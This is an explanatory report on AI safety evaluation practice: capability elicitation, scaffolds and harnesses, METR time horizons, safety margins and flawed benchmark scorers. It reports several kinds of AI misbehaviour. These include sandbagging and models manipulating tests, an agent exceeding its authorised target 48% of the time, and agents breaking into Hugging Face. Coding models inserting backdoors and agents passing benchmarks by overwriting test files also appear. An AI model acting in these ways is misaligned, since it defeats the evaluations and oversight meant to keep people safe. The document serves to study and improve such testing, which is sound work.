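# Evaluation engineering and capability elicitation skills in AI safety testing

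## What are evaluation engineering and capability elicitation?

Evaluation engineering is building, running and checking tests of AI models. Capability elicitation is getting a model to perform as well as it can on such a test. Both are part of AI safety testing, in which companies, governments and independent groups try to find out whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone break into computer networks. The result is usually a number that developers and officials use to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards to put around it. That number depends on the testers as well as the model, because faulty software or clumsy instructions can make a strong model look weak.

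Most of these models are large language models, which take in and produce text. Developers train them in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing and code. In post-training, the developer trains it further to follow instructions, solve problems and refuse certain requests. Fine-tuning is additional training on a smaller set of examples, often for a single subject or kind of task.

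Elicitation starts after the developer has finished training the model. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, lists the main methods: rewording the instructions (prompt engineering), searching for the settings that give the strongest performance, fine-tuning, bypassing the safeguards that block some answers, and building software around the model that extends what it can do.

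### One run, from instructions to score

Suppose testers want to know whether a model can repair a broken server. An engineer sets up a small machine whose website is down and plants two faults: a configuration file points to a security certificate that does not exist, and old log files have filled the disk. The engineer tells the model only that the website is down and that it must bring the site back without losing any customer records.

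The model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to operate the machine. A scaffold is the program around the model that lets it act in steps, use tools and manage its memory. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a description of one tool, a command line. The model replies with a command, perhaps one to read the server's error log. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back for the next step. Forty rounds of this would be normal. If the conversation becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the scaffold shortens the older parts. Testers call the model and its scaffold together an agent.

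The commands run inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep mistaken or hostile commands from doing damage outside it. The testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt (tokens are the word fragments in which models process text). If the budget is too small, an attempt can end when the model is two commands away from a repair.

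The scorer, which can be code, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt succeeded. For the server, a few lines of code are enough to request the home page, count the customer records and return a one or a zero. Other tasks need judgement. To grade written answers, the AI Security Institute has used language models with rubrics written by subject experts, and has checked the models' grades against human ones.

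To find out why the model scored zero, the testers read the transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. The model may have looked in the wrong place for an hour, or the scaffold may have cut off each error message after the first line, so the model never saw the name of the missing certificate. The second case is a spurious failure, which is caused by a bug, a refusal or another easily fixed fault and is weak evidence about the model's ability.

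The harness is the software that runs this whole procedure. It gives tasks to the model, runs the model's actions, scores the results and keeps the logs. The harness measures the system being tested, which includes the scaffold. The two are easy to confuse, and the industry uses the terms loosely. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its model, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses "Codex harness" to mean the program through which the company's coding agent works, which this report calls a scaffold.

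The two are also hard to separate in practice. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, the AI Security Institute's open-source framework. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models on the same tasks under both. Two of them, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria. METR interprets this as a sign that these models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts, which had also changed in the move.

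A single run is also weak evidence, because a model may repair the server in one run and fail in the next. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the group updates as it tests new models, describes a standard procedure of six independent runs per task. If the invented agent repaired the server in four of six runs, its success rate would be 67%.

Before those runs, METR picks a scaffold and fixes spurious failures on a small dev set, whose tasks serve only to improve the elicitation. It then measures the model on a separate, larger test set. If the testers had refined their scaffold on the broken server, the scaffold might contain what amounts to a hint about certificates, which would make the score too high. METR estimates that its thousand or so runs should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks,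 tasks need repair and people have to review suspicious runs.

The 67% therefore applies to an agent under particular conditions. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) separates the identity of the system (its name, version and any fine-tuning) from its "operational context" (the settings, tools and token limit). A reader needs both pieces of information to know what the figure describes.

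### Capability and behaviour

The server task is a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do when it is helped and motivated to do its best. A behavioural evaluation tests what a model tends to do, such as deceive or flatter, when it could do otherwise. The same server can be used for both. For a behavioural evaluation, testers could leave the password to a neighbouring machine in a file, tell the model to stay on its own machine, and make the repair very hard without that password. They would then check whether the model disobeys the instruction, and a successful repair may be a bad outcome because the model may have used the password to achieve it.

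OpenAI's announcement includes figures for both capability and behaviour. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. After its agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, OpenAI also built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra lacks the skill to do so, and the ExploitBench score doesn't show how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything.

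Tests of the same subject can measure either capability or behaviour. Carro and colleagues count deception among the capabilities an evaluation might target, and a tester can ask whether a model is able to mislead someone on request. Whether it misleads people without being asked is a behavioural question that requires a different set-up.

### The time horizon

A model's success rate on one server is weak evidence of its general ability, and an average over many tasks depends on which tasks are included. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as a unit that people can picture. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs to do the task.

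The measurement begins with people. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If three engineers repaired the server in 30, 45 and 80 minutes, it would count as a 48-minute task. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on short tasks towards zero on long ones:

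$$p = \sigma\big(\beta(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the agent's horizon, and *β* is how steeply *p* falls as *t* increases. Fitting the curve gives *h* and *β*. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half, so the horizon is the human task time at which the agent has a 50% chance of success.

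With natural logarithms and *β* set to 1, the formula reduces to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). An agent with a horizon of 120 minutes would then have a 71% chance of completing the 48-minute server task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. Its chance would reach 80% only on tasks of 30 minutes or less, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

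The 170 tasks ranged from picking out a shell script in a list of file names (three seconds) to speeding up a trading program with custom graphics-chip code (eight hours), and some were longer. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. The horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months.

Those figures are out of date. METR's January 2026 revision, which used 228 tasks, put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes (confidence interval 170 to 729). By May 2026, METR was warning that its suite could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal's (2026) news report *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, which draws on coverage in The Information, states that the best models now finish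 tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time has fallen to roughly 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. The person is also assumed to be new to the job. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times.

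The 50 per cent success rate used to define a time horizon is an average over tasks on which an agent's success varies widely. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. This variation is a reason to be cautious about inferring that agents have a fixed or falling chance of breaking down with each minute of work. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) explains that a cross-section of tasks cannot separate changes in the risk of failure during a task from differences between tasks.

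The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains.

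### From benchmarks to safety tests

The practice grew out of benchmarking, which compares machine-learning models on a fixed set of problems. By the early 2020s there were many benchmarks, each of which could be run in many ways, so two laboratories could report different scores for the same model. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, released an evaluation harness, a single program that could run many benchmarks. BIG-bench (2022) pooled 204 tasks from about 450 authors. In the same year a Stanford group published HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, largely to make comparisons fair. Until then, developers had tested the average model on about 18% of HELM's core scenarios. The Stanford group raised that to 96% and tested all 30 models under the same conditions.

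Testing for dangerous capabilities became an organised activity in 2023. ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested GPT-4 before its release to see whether it could gather resources and copy itself without human help. The team became independent that December and took the name METR. The large laboratories set up their own testing programmes, and the British institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has been testing models since November 2023.

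*Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes an early full set of dangerous capability tests. It tested the first Gemini models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation and reasoning about themselves, and found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities. METR's *Resources*, from the same period, is a public kit with tasks that would take a human up to a week, a standard format for writing new tasks, and elicitation guidelines that a small, experienced team could hopefully follow within a month. The models of that period are far behind today's, and their scores are only of historical interest.

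Benchmarks rank models, so they must test every model the same way. Safety testers inherited the benchmarkers' tools but use them to find out how capable a single model can be. The AI Security Institute describes its target as the "ceiling" that a well-motivated actor could reach, and admits it is still far from it. It also asks developers for a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusing, which is never released to the public.

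The time horizon falls somewhere between the two aims. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR ran most of its original models in one common scaffold but altered it slightly for o1 and o1-preview. Someone who only wanted to rank the models might object to that change.

In the broken server example, one model might keep failing because it writes its commands in a format that the scaffold does not accept, a problem that ten minutes' work on the scaffold would fix. A benchmark designer has a reason to leave the scaffold alone, since the other models got no such help. But a safety tester who leaves it alone is under-eliciting the model, which means testing it so poorly that its score falls well short of what it could do. The elicitation gap is the difference between the measured score and the score that plausible further effort would reach. Anyone who later takes the model and fixes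 the scaffold will close part of that gap.

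## Why do safety testers fear underestimating a model?

If a safety test scores a model too low, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs, whereas the same error on a benchmark loses the developer a place in a ranking. Testers worry more about underestimating a model than about overestimating it because a model's success on a test proves much more than its failure does.

### A score is a lower bound

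Suppose testers want to know whether an agent can break into a protected network. If it gets in, and they confirm that it did not exploit a bug in the test or remember a published solution, they have shown that the model can do it with at least one combination of prompt, scaffold and token budget. If it fails, they have learned only that the combination they tried failed. To conclude that the model cannot break in, they would have to rule out every combination, including those nobody has thought of yet.

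In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. Failures don't set an upper bound, because further training, a better scaffold or a new way of using the model may turn them into successes. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting one kind of software flaw rose from 5% to 71% when another team wrote a new scaffold.

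A failure is still some evidence. How much depends on how good the testers are at finding an ability that exists. Let *q* be the probability that they would miss it. Suppose they start with even odds that the model has the ability, and that a model without it always fails. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{ability} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{q}{1+q}$$

If testers think there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability and then fail to find it, how far they can lower that estimate depends on *q*, the chance that they would miss the ability if it were there. The estimate falls to 9% if *q* is 0.1, but only to 33% if *q* is 0.5 and to 47% if *q* is 0.9. Nobody knows *q*, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that there is no principled way to tell whether testers have elicited a model's best performance.

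A company considering releasing a model without extra safeguards still needs an upper bound on what anyone could do with it, and people will keep trying to get more out of the model long after the test ends. Suppose one person in a thousand would think of the approach that gets the model to succeed at a task. A team of 20 testers would have a 98% chance of missing it, but among 10,000 users working independently, the chance that nobody finds it is below 1 in 20,000. Researchers will also publish scaffolds and training methods that did not exist during testing.

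In its elicitation guidelines, METR gives three reasons for measuring a model after some effort to improve it, rather than exactly as it comes:

- People may be able to alter the model itself. Anyone can do so if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. So can a thief who steals them, or the developer's own staff.
- Even if the weights are secure, a widely available model will have users who try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to put a ceiling on what they might achieve.
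- The developer may have adjusted the model so that it fails the particular tasks in the test but keeps most of the relevant ability. Testers who actively try to raise the score are harder to fool.

The last reason is that developers have an incentive to score low on tests for dangerous capabilities, since a low score can save them months of work on safeguards. On ordinary benchmarks, they benefit from high scores.

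### What people can extract, and what the model might do by itself

An ability that testers missed could emerge through an attacker's effort, or without an attacker, because the model behaves differently in real use than it did in the test. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* separates the two cases. Human-bounding elicitation estimates the most dangerous a person could make the model by prompting it, building a scaffold or fine-tuning it. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous the model might become by itself if something in deployment unlocks behaviour that the testers never saw.

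In both cases the developer tests a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous as the real thing. A red team stands in for human attackers, and the developer can judge whether it is good enough mostly by comparing its labour and skill with theirs. Redwood Research imagines a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who would outnumber the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists and would each probably be more skilled. If the contractors cannot get dangerous help from the model, lone terrorists probably can't either.

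A red team of a hundred contractors can't match the combined work of everyone who builds open-source AI tools, and terrorists will also have access to the methods those people publish. Redwood Research proposes repeating the test as methods improve, since the red team can read the same publications. This works only while the model stays on secure servers. The developer can still restrict it there if later testing shows it is dangerous, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

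A model acting by itself is harder to assess, because counting staff no longer helps. Redwood Research describes a developer who worries that a model used to write software will insert backdoors, hidden flaws that let an intruder in later. The developer gives the model programming problems, and a red team prompts it to insert backdoors while the usual monitoring is in place to catch them. The developer then uses the results to make a cautious estimate of how many backdoors an ill-intentioned model could insert over a whole deployment.

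Testers will underestimate a model if it holds back during the exercise. Training a helpful-only version should remove any reluctance that appears across many tasks, such as a general aversion to causing harm, because that reluctance is likely to show up during the training. Redwood Research is less confident that this would remove sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, on a handful of strategically important tests, which the training might never cover. Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself may work. Such selective failure could look odd to someone who knows what the model can usually do, but a low score would not stand out where nobody knows what to expect, as with a model's ability to manipulate its own internal workings.

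When Redwood Research wrote this, it judged that models were barely capable of the reasoning that targeted sandbagging requires, but that is less reassuring now. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, declines in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to guarantee that it will always be able to argue that its models won't commit sabotage, because the technology "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

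### How the safety margin decides the outcome

Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that could succeed on 50% of a set of network break-in tasks. Its new model succeeds on 38%. The testers cannot observe the elicitation gap, but they think 4, 10 and 20 points are all plausible. With more effort, then, the model would reach 42%, 48% or 58%, and only 58% crosses the threshold.

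A safety margin is an amount the company adds to the measured score before comparing it with the threshold. METR's example protocol for testing autonomous abilities includes one. The size of the margin depends on the decision. For example, a company that plans to publish the weights has to allow for possible fine-tuning by strangers. The table shows how a small margin and a large one affect the result for the 38% model.

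| True elicitation gap | Score within reach | Margin of 5 points (38 + 5 = 43) | Margin of 15 points (38 + 15 = 53) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 42% | Release without extra safeguards, correctly | Safeguards that were not needed |
| 10 points | 48% | Release without extra safeguards, correctly | Safeguards that were not needed |
| 20 points | 58% | Release of a dangerous model without safeguards | Safeguards, correctly |

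The measurement is 38% in every cell, so the outcome depends on whether the margin is larger than 12 points, the distance from 38 to 50. In the middle row, the company with the small margin was lucky, because its margin was only half the real gap.

The choice of margin depends on what each error costs. A false alarm delays the model, takes engineers away from other work and keeps a useful tool from honest users, including the people who defend networks. A miss gives attackers an ability that nobody has prepared for. If the testers put the probability of a gap above 12 points at *p*, the larger margin is the cheaper policy on average when

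$$p \times C_{\text{miss}} > (1-p) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

With *p* at 20%, that condition holds whenever a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or badly injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A month's delay is minor by comparison. Most misses would not end in catastrophe, though, so the harm from a miss has to be scaled down by the chance that somebody uses the ability to cause one. That chance is very hard to estimate, and people who disagree about margins often disagree because they estimate it differently.

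Statistical noise also uses up part of the 12 points. If the 38% comes from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs up to about 47.5%, which leaves 2.5 points for everything else. With 400 tasks, it runs up to about 43%. Under METR's protocol, evaluators who need to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold must rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below it (with a correction for stopping early), or else treat the model as above it. Extra runs don't reduce the elicitation gap, because if the scaffold is bad, they only measure more precisely how the model performs with that scaffold.

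Companies also need to allow for growth in a model's capabilities between tests, because they keep training and improving it. The usual plan is to look for a milder precursor of the dangerous ability and act when it appears. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways this plan can fail. The dangerous ability may appear after the precursor but before the next scheduled test, or the two may appear together. A better elicitation method could cause the second failure without any change to the model.

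METR's guidelines ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team then tries to beat their score, and someone later compares the model's projected ability with what it turned out to do. METR calls its recommendations informed guesses, and had not carried out a full evaluation by this method when it published the guidelines.

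### What companies and the EU require

Anthropic's original policy called for testers to use 1% of compute for elicitation and to leave a sixfold buffer for further scaling. In October 2024, it replaced both figures with general requirements to match the efforts potential adversaries would make and to estimate informally how further scaling and research would change the results. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was too immature to support a confident figure for the buffer.

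Anthropic had also found the old rules hard to follow. Reviewing the policy's first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. In one domain, the tests were not explicitly designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low.

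Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has no specific rule on elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, for example through capability evaluations, and to publish its reasoning in a Risk Report every three to six months. Unlike a fixed percentage of compute, a written argument can take account of new methods. But outsiders have no stated standard for judging whether the testers tried hard enough.

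The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, includes the lower-bound argument. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from the newsletter AI Lab Watch, quotes the company as regarding "any one-time capability elicitation" in a frontier model as a lower bound. The framework sets High and Critical thresholds for several kinds of ability. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity, for example, needs security controls and, before an external release, safeguards against misuse. But the commentary notes that the framework doesn't describe the capability evaluations in detail, so here too the testers decide how much effort to make.

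OpenAI applied the framework to GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. After a few days of internal tests, OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not "rule out" critical cyber capabilities. This wording places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to call the model safe. After more evaluations, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model met the threshold, because with the right tools and access it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

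By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in mid-August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as a goal the company was building towards. A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe. Like Anthropic's Risk Reports, safety cases would make the quality of elicitation one step in a longer argument.

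Google DeepMind's original 2024 Frontier Safety Framework explicitly discussed a safety buffer between the warning signs and the dangerous ability, according to Barnett and Thiergart.

The EU AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a chapter on safety and security. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices line up with the code and with a California law, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document applies to models OpenAI has deployed externally, and to some internal models when the risk is that a model gets around human oversight. METR (2025) offers developers a template for such documents, drawn mainly from the code's safety chapter, but says it does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company could complete the whole template even if it had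 tested its model badly.

### Can any test give an upper bound?

Barnett and Thiergart think testing cannot show that a model lacks a capability, and they do not expect more thorough testing to change this. They think the limit applies to any method that judges a model by its observed behaviour. They also warn that a model might learn during use. If it has some of the skills a dangerous task requires, or narrowly lacks all of them, it might learn what it lacks from the material it is given, and testers cannot try every document it may one day read.

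Redwood Research, on the other hand, defines a capability evaluation as something that produces an upper bound. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because Redwood Research's bound applies to particular models in a particular deployment and assumes that the stand-ins are as dangerous as the people and models they replace. Barnett and Thiergart accept something similar for misuse. They agree that testers who can outdo the attackers can, in principle, find out what attackers could do with an existing model, but they doubt that current testers are good enough. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, especially with helpful-only models and fine-tuning that amateurs lack. But they may not outdo a state with money and specialists, and a thief with the weights has nearly the same advantages as they do.

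Researchers disagree mainly about models that act by themselves. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misaligned system, one whose aims conflict with its developer's, could be far better at using its own abilities than testers are at drawing them out. Fine-tuning can bring out skills that people know how to demonstrate, but nobody can supply training examples of an attack that no human has discovered. Redwood Research shares much of this concern but calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". On that view, testers can make progress by studying how and when elicitation fails.

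Nobody can prove that no future technique will work, but a probabilistic bound may be enough for many decisions. Testers can measure how much the score rises as they put in two, four and eight times the effort, extend the trend to the effort an attacker could manage, and state how likely they are to be wrong. METR suggests estimating such trends. In the same protocol, it also judged, as a rough bound, that a model with a horizon of less than an hour (calculated slightly differently from how METR does it now) was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. Frontier models passed that level long ago, so the bound no longer covers them. Extrapolation is also least reliable when somebody has a new idea, as GPT-4 Turbo's jump from 5% to 71% illustrates.

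Upper bounds of this kind are therefore only as reliable as the comparison between the testers and whatever they stand in for. The comparison is fairly convincing when a model runs on secure servers and faces amateur attackers. It is much weaker when the weights are published, because it then covers only the methods known so far, and weakest when the model may be hiding what it can do.

### Does worst-case testing overstate the risk?

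Cautious assumptions add up. For the model that scored 38% on 100 tasks, a careful tester adds 9.5 points for noise and another 15 for elicitation, then compares the total of 62.5% with a threshold that the company may already have set well below the point of real danger. If the true elicitation gap is 4 points, the company is holding back a model that would score 42% because of an estimate of 62.5%.

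Anthropic has had to correct for this kind of caution. Its early policy treated the ability to replicate and adapt autonomously as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In 2024 the company decided that the levels of this ability it first considered did not require those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts further testing. It also dropped a rule requiring comprehensive tests every three months, because the schedule had led teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

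Precautions also use resources. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. And the attackers testers worry about may not want an ability that takes great effort to elicit. Barnett and Thiergart concede that sophisticated groups may find it easier to do a job themselves than to elicit the work from a model that is no better at it than they are. They expect this to change once models exceed human ability or make attacks cheap at scale.

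One reply is that testers need only match what realistic attackers would do, as Anthropic's 2024 rules required, and not what an ideal attacker could do. METR's reply is to set very conservative thresholds for a first round of testing, but to have developers whose models cross one often respond by pausing to build better tests, rather than by paying for protection against a risk that may not exist. METR acknowledges that a company under commercial pressure could design the new tests so that its model passes, so it wants independent experts to scrutinise them.

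Better elicitation can also prevent false alarms. Suppose the company with the 15-point margin gives its testers another month. They rebuild the scaffold, fine-tune the model and raise the score to 44%, but nothing they try after that raises it further. A second team can't get a higher score either. The company can now justify cutting the margin from 15 points to 4, which brings the adjusted score to 48%, low enough to clear the model. That leaves only 2 points for noise, so the testers would need several thousand runs to be sure.

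## How is a trustworthy test harness built?

A safety margin allows for incomplete elicitation, and extra runs reduce noise, but neither makes up for broken test software. Engineers have to look for faults that make a capable model fail and faults that let a model pass without doing the work.

The Inspect framework is a useful example because many testers use it, including METR, which moved to it in 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) released it as open-source software in April 2024.

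### The parts and how they fit together

An Inspect evaluation starts from a dataset, which holds the instructions for each task, any files it needs and a target that defines success. A solver produces the attempt. For a short question the solver may be a single call to the model, and for longer work it is an agent like the one in the broken-server example. The sandbox, scorer and log do the same jobs as in that example, and limits on tokens, time or messages can end the attempt early. In outline:

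```
for task in dataset:
    for attempt in 1 to 6:
        box = new_sandbox(task.files)
        conversation = [task.instructions]
        while within_limits(tokens, time, messages):
            reply = model(conversation)
            if reply says the job is finished: stop
            output = box.run(reply.command)
            add reply and output to conversation
        score = scorer(box, reply, task.target)
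        log(conversation, score, reason_for_stopping)
        destroy(box)
```

Each attempt gets a new sandbox, so nothing the model did in one attempt can affect the next. The log records why each attempt ended, because a model scores zero whether it wrongly declares the job finished or runs out of tokens.

Inspect Evals is a public collection of tests written for Inspect. The collection's *Best Practices for Evaluations* asks contributors to let users replace the dataset, solver, scorer or grading model without rewriting the rest. A safety tester can then put a better scaffold around a model and still score it the same way.

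The table shows how common faults in each part would affect the broken-server test.

| Part | Fault | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Instructions cut off | The model never reads that it must keep the customer records, and deletes them to free disk space | Too low |
| Solver | Prompt gives the wrong syntax for the tool | Every command returns an error | Too low |
| Model connection | Rate limit (the provider refuses requests above a set number per minute) | Replies stop arriving, and the harness records a failure | Too low |
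| Sandbox | Missing file | No valid certificate exists on the machine, so no repair can work | Too low |
| Sandbox | Leftovers from an earlier attempt | The website already works when the model logs in | Too high |
| Limits | Time-out too short | The attempt ends while the model is clearing old log files | Too low |
| Scorer | Accepts only one solution | The website works, but the configuration file differs from the expected one | Too low |
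| Scorer | Accepts an empty attempt | The scorer counts the customer records but never requests the home page | Too high |

Most of these faults lower the score, because one broken part can stop a repair. The effect grows with the length of the task. If each round has a 1% chance of permanently losing the connection to the model, an otherwise perfect agent will finish a forty-round repair only 67% of the time.

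A harness can hide such failures by recording them as zeros. Inspect Evals tells contributors to let most errors crash the run, since a crash is hard to overlook. It also advises them to run a capable model on the task and set limits based on how many turns, tokens and seconds it uses. A message limit can disadvantage models that write out a plan in one turn and act on it in the next. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual caps on computation changes both the measured capability of agents and how quickly frontier capabilities appear to improve.

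A test can also stop working over time. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined OSWorld, which tests whether agents can operate a computer. In its web browser section, 13 of 46 tasks no longer worked because the live websites they relied on had changed their layout, addresses or functions. The broken tasks lowered the leading open-source agent's score by 28 percentage points. Using frozen copies of the websites would have prevented this. Inspect Evals has contributors pin each dataset to a fixed version for the same reason.

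### When the scorer is wrong

Zhu and colleagues describe two conditions that a test of agents has to meet. The first, task validity, is that an agent should be able to solve the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. The second, outcome validity, is that the scorer should report success if and only if the agent has solved the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results.

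τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, had one of the strangest faults. In 38% of its airline tasks the customer asks for something impossible, such as a change to a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response is to refuse, so the scorer checked that the booking database was the same at the end as at the start. An agent that returned nothing at all passed every one of these tasks. Its 38% beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which scored about 35%.

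An empty agent could score 38%, but that figure does not show how much the published scores of real agents were inflated. The same is true of the 100% that an agent could score on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving anything, by overwriting the files that tested its work. There is better evidence of actual inflation for KernelBench, a benchmark in which models write fast programs for graphics chips. Its tests varied the numbers in the input data but not the data's shape. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that an earlier research team had reported, they found that the benchmark had overestimated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

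Whether a scorer's mistakes raise or lower a result depends partly on how good the model is. Let *s* be the share of attempts in which the model really succeeds, *r* the chance that the scorer rejects a success, and *a* the chance that it accepts a failure. The measured score *m* is then

$$m = s(1-r) + (1-s)a$$

If *r* is 20% and *a* is 5%, a weak model that succeeds 10% of the time will score 12.5%. A strong model that succeeds 90% of the time will score 72.5%, and a perfect one only 80%. As models improve, wrongful rejections matter more and produce a plateau that is easy to mistake for a limit of the models.

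SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of AI programming. Each problem comes from a real fault in an open-source Python project. The model gets a description of the fault and the unrepaired code, but not the tests that score its work. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* describes two sets of tests, one to check that the fault is gone and one to check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI made the Verified version in 2024 because the original rejected correct repairs and had vague descriptions, and because it wanted a reliable test for its Preparedness Framework. Three engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500.

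By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and insisted on details of one particular solution. One test required a function with a specific name, which the description never mentioned, so a repair that used any other name failed.
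- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not ask for. In one case the original programmer had fixed three faults at once. The description covered one of them, and the tests covered all three.
- The other 5.1% had various other problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because a model struggled with them. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full 500. A model that could neither guess nor remember the unstated requirements would have trouble scoring much above 84%, so the benchmark could measure little improvement beyond 80.9%. OpenAI also found that models had memorised some of the answers, which raises scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

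Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work which found that agents could also pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with an incorrect repair, and that 24% of the top 50 positions on its leaderboard were wrong as a result.

Safety testers have more reason to worry about the rejected repairs. Someone will usually read the transcript of a suspicious success because it may reveal a dangerous capability, but a failure on a hard task looks normal. Three expert reviews of each problem had missed the flaws OpenAI found, and engineers discovered them when they went back to the problems that a strong model kept failing.

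### Checking that a task can be solved

A gold solver is a script that carries out a known correct solution. For the broken server, it would correct the certificate path and delete the old log files, and the scorer should then return a one. A zero means something in the task is broken. An agent that does nothing is just as useful, since it should always fail. Running one on τ-bench would have exposed the airline problem in minutes.

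Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in trial runs. If agents keep failing easy tasks, the tasks may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. In CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, agents consistently passed one kind of task, in which they were supposed to make a web application contact a certain server but could contact it themselves. Success rates fell by 10% once the researchers closed this route. Another CVE-Bench check looked for traces of an attack in a log without confirming that the attack had worked, which had inflated results by 32.5%.

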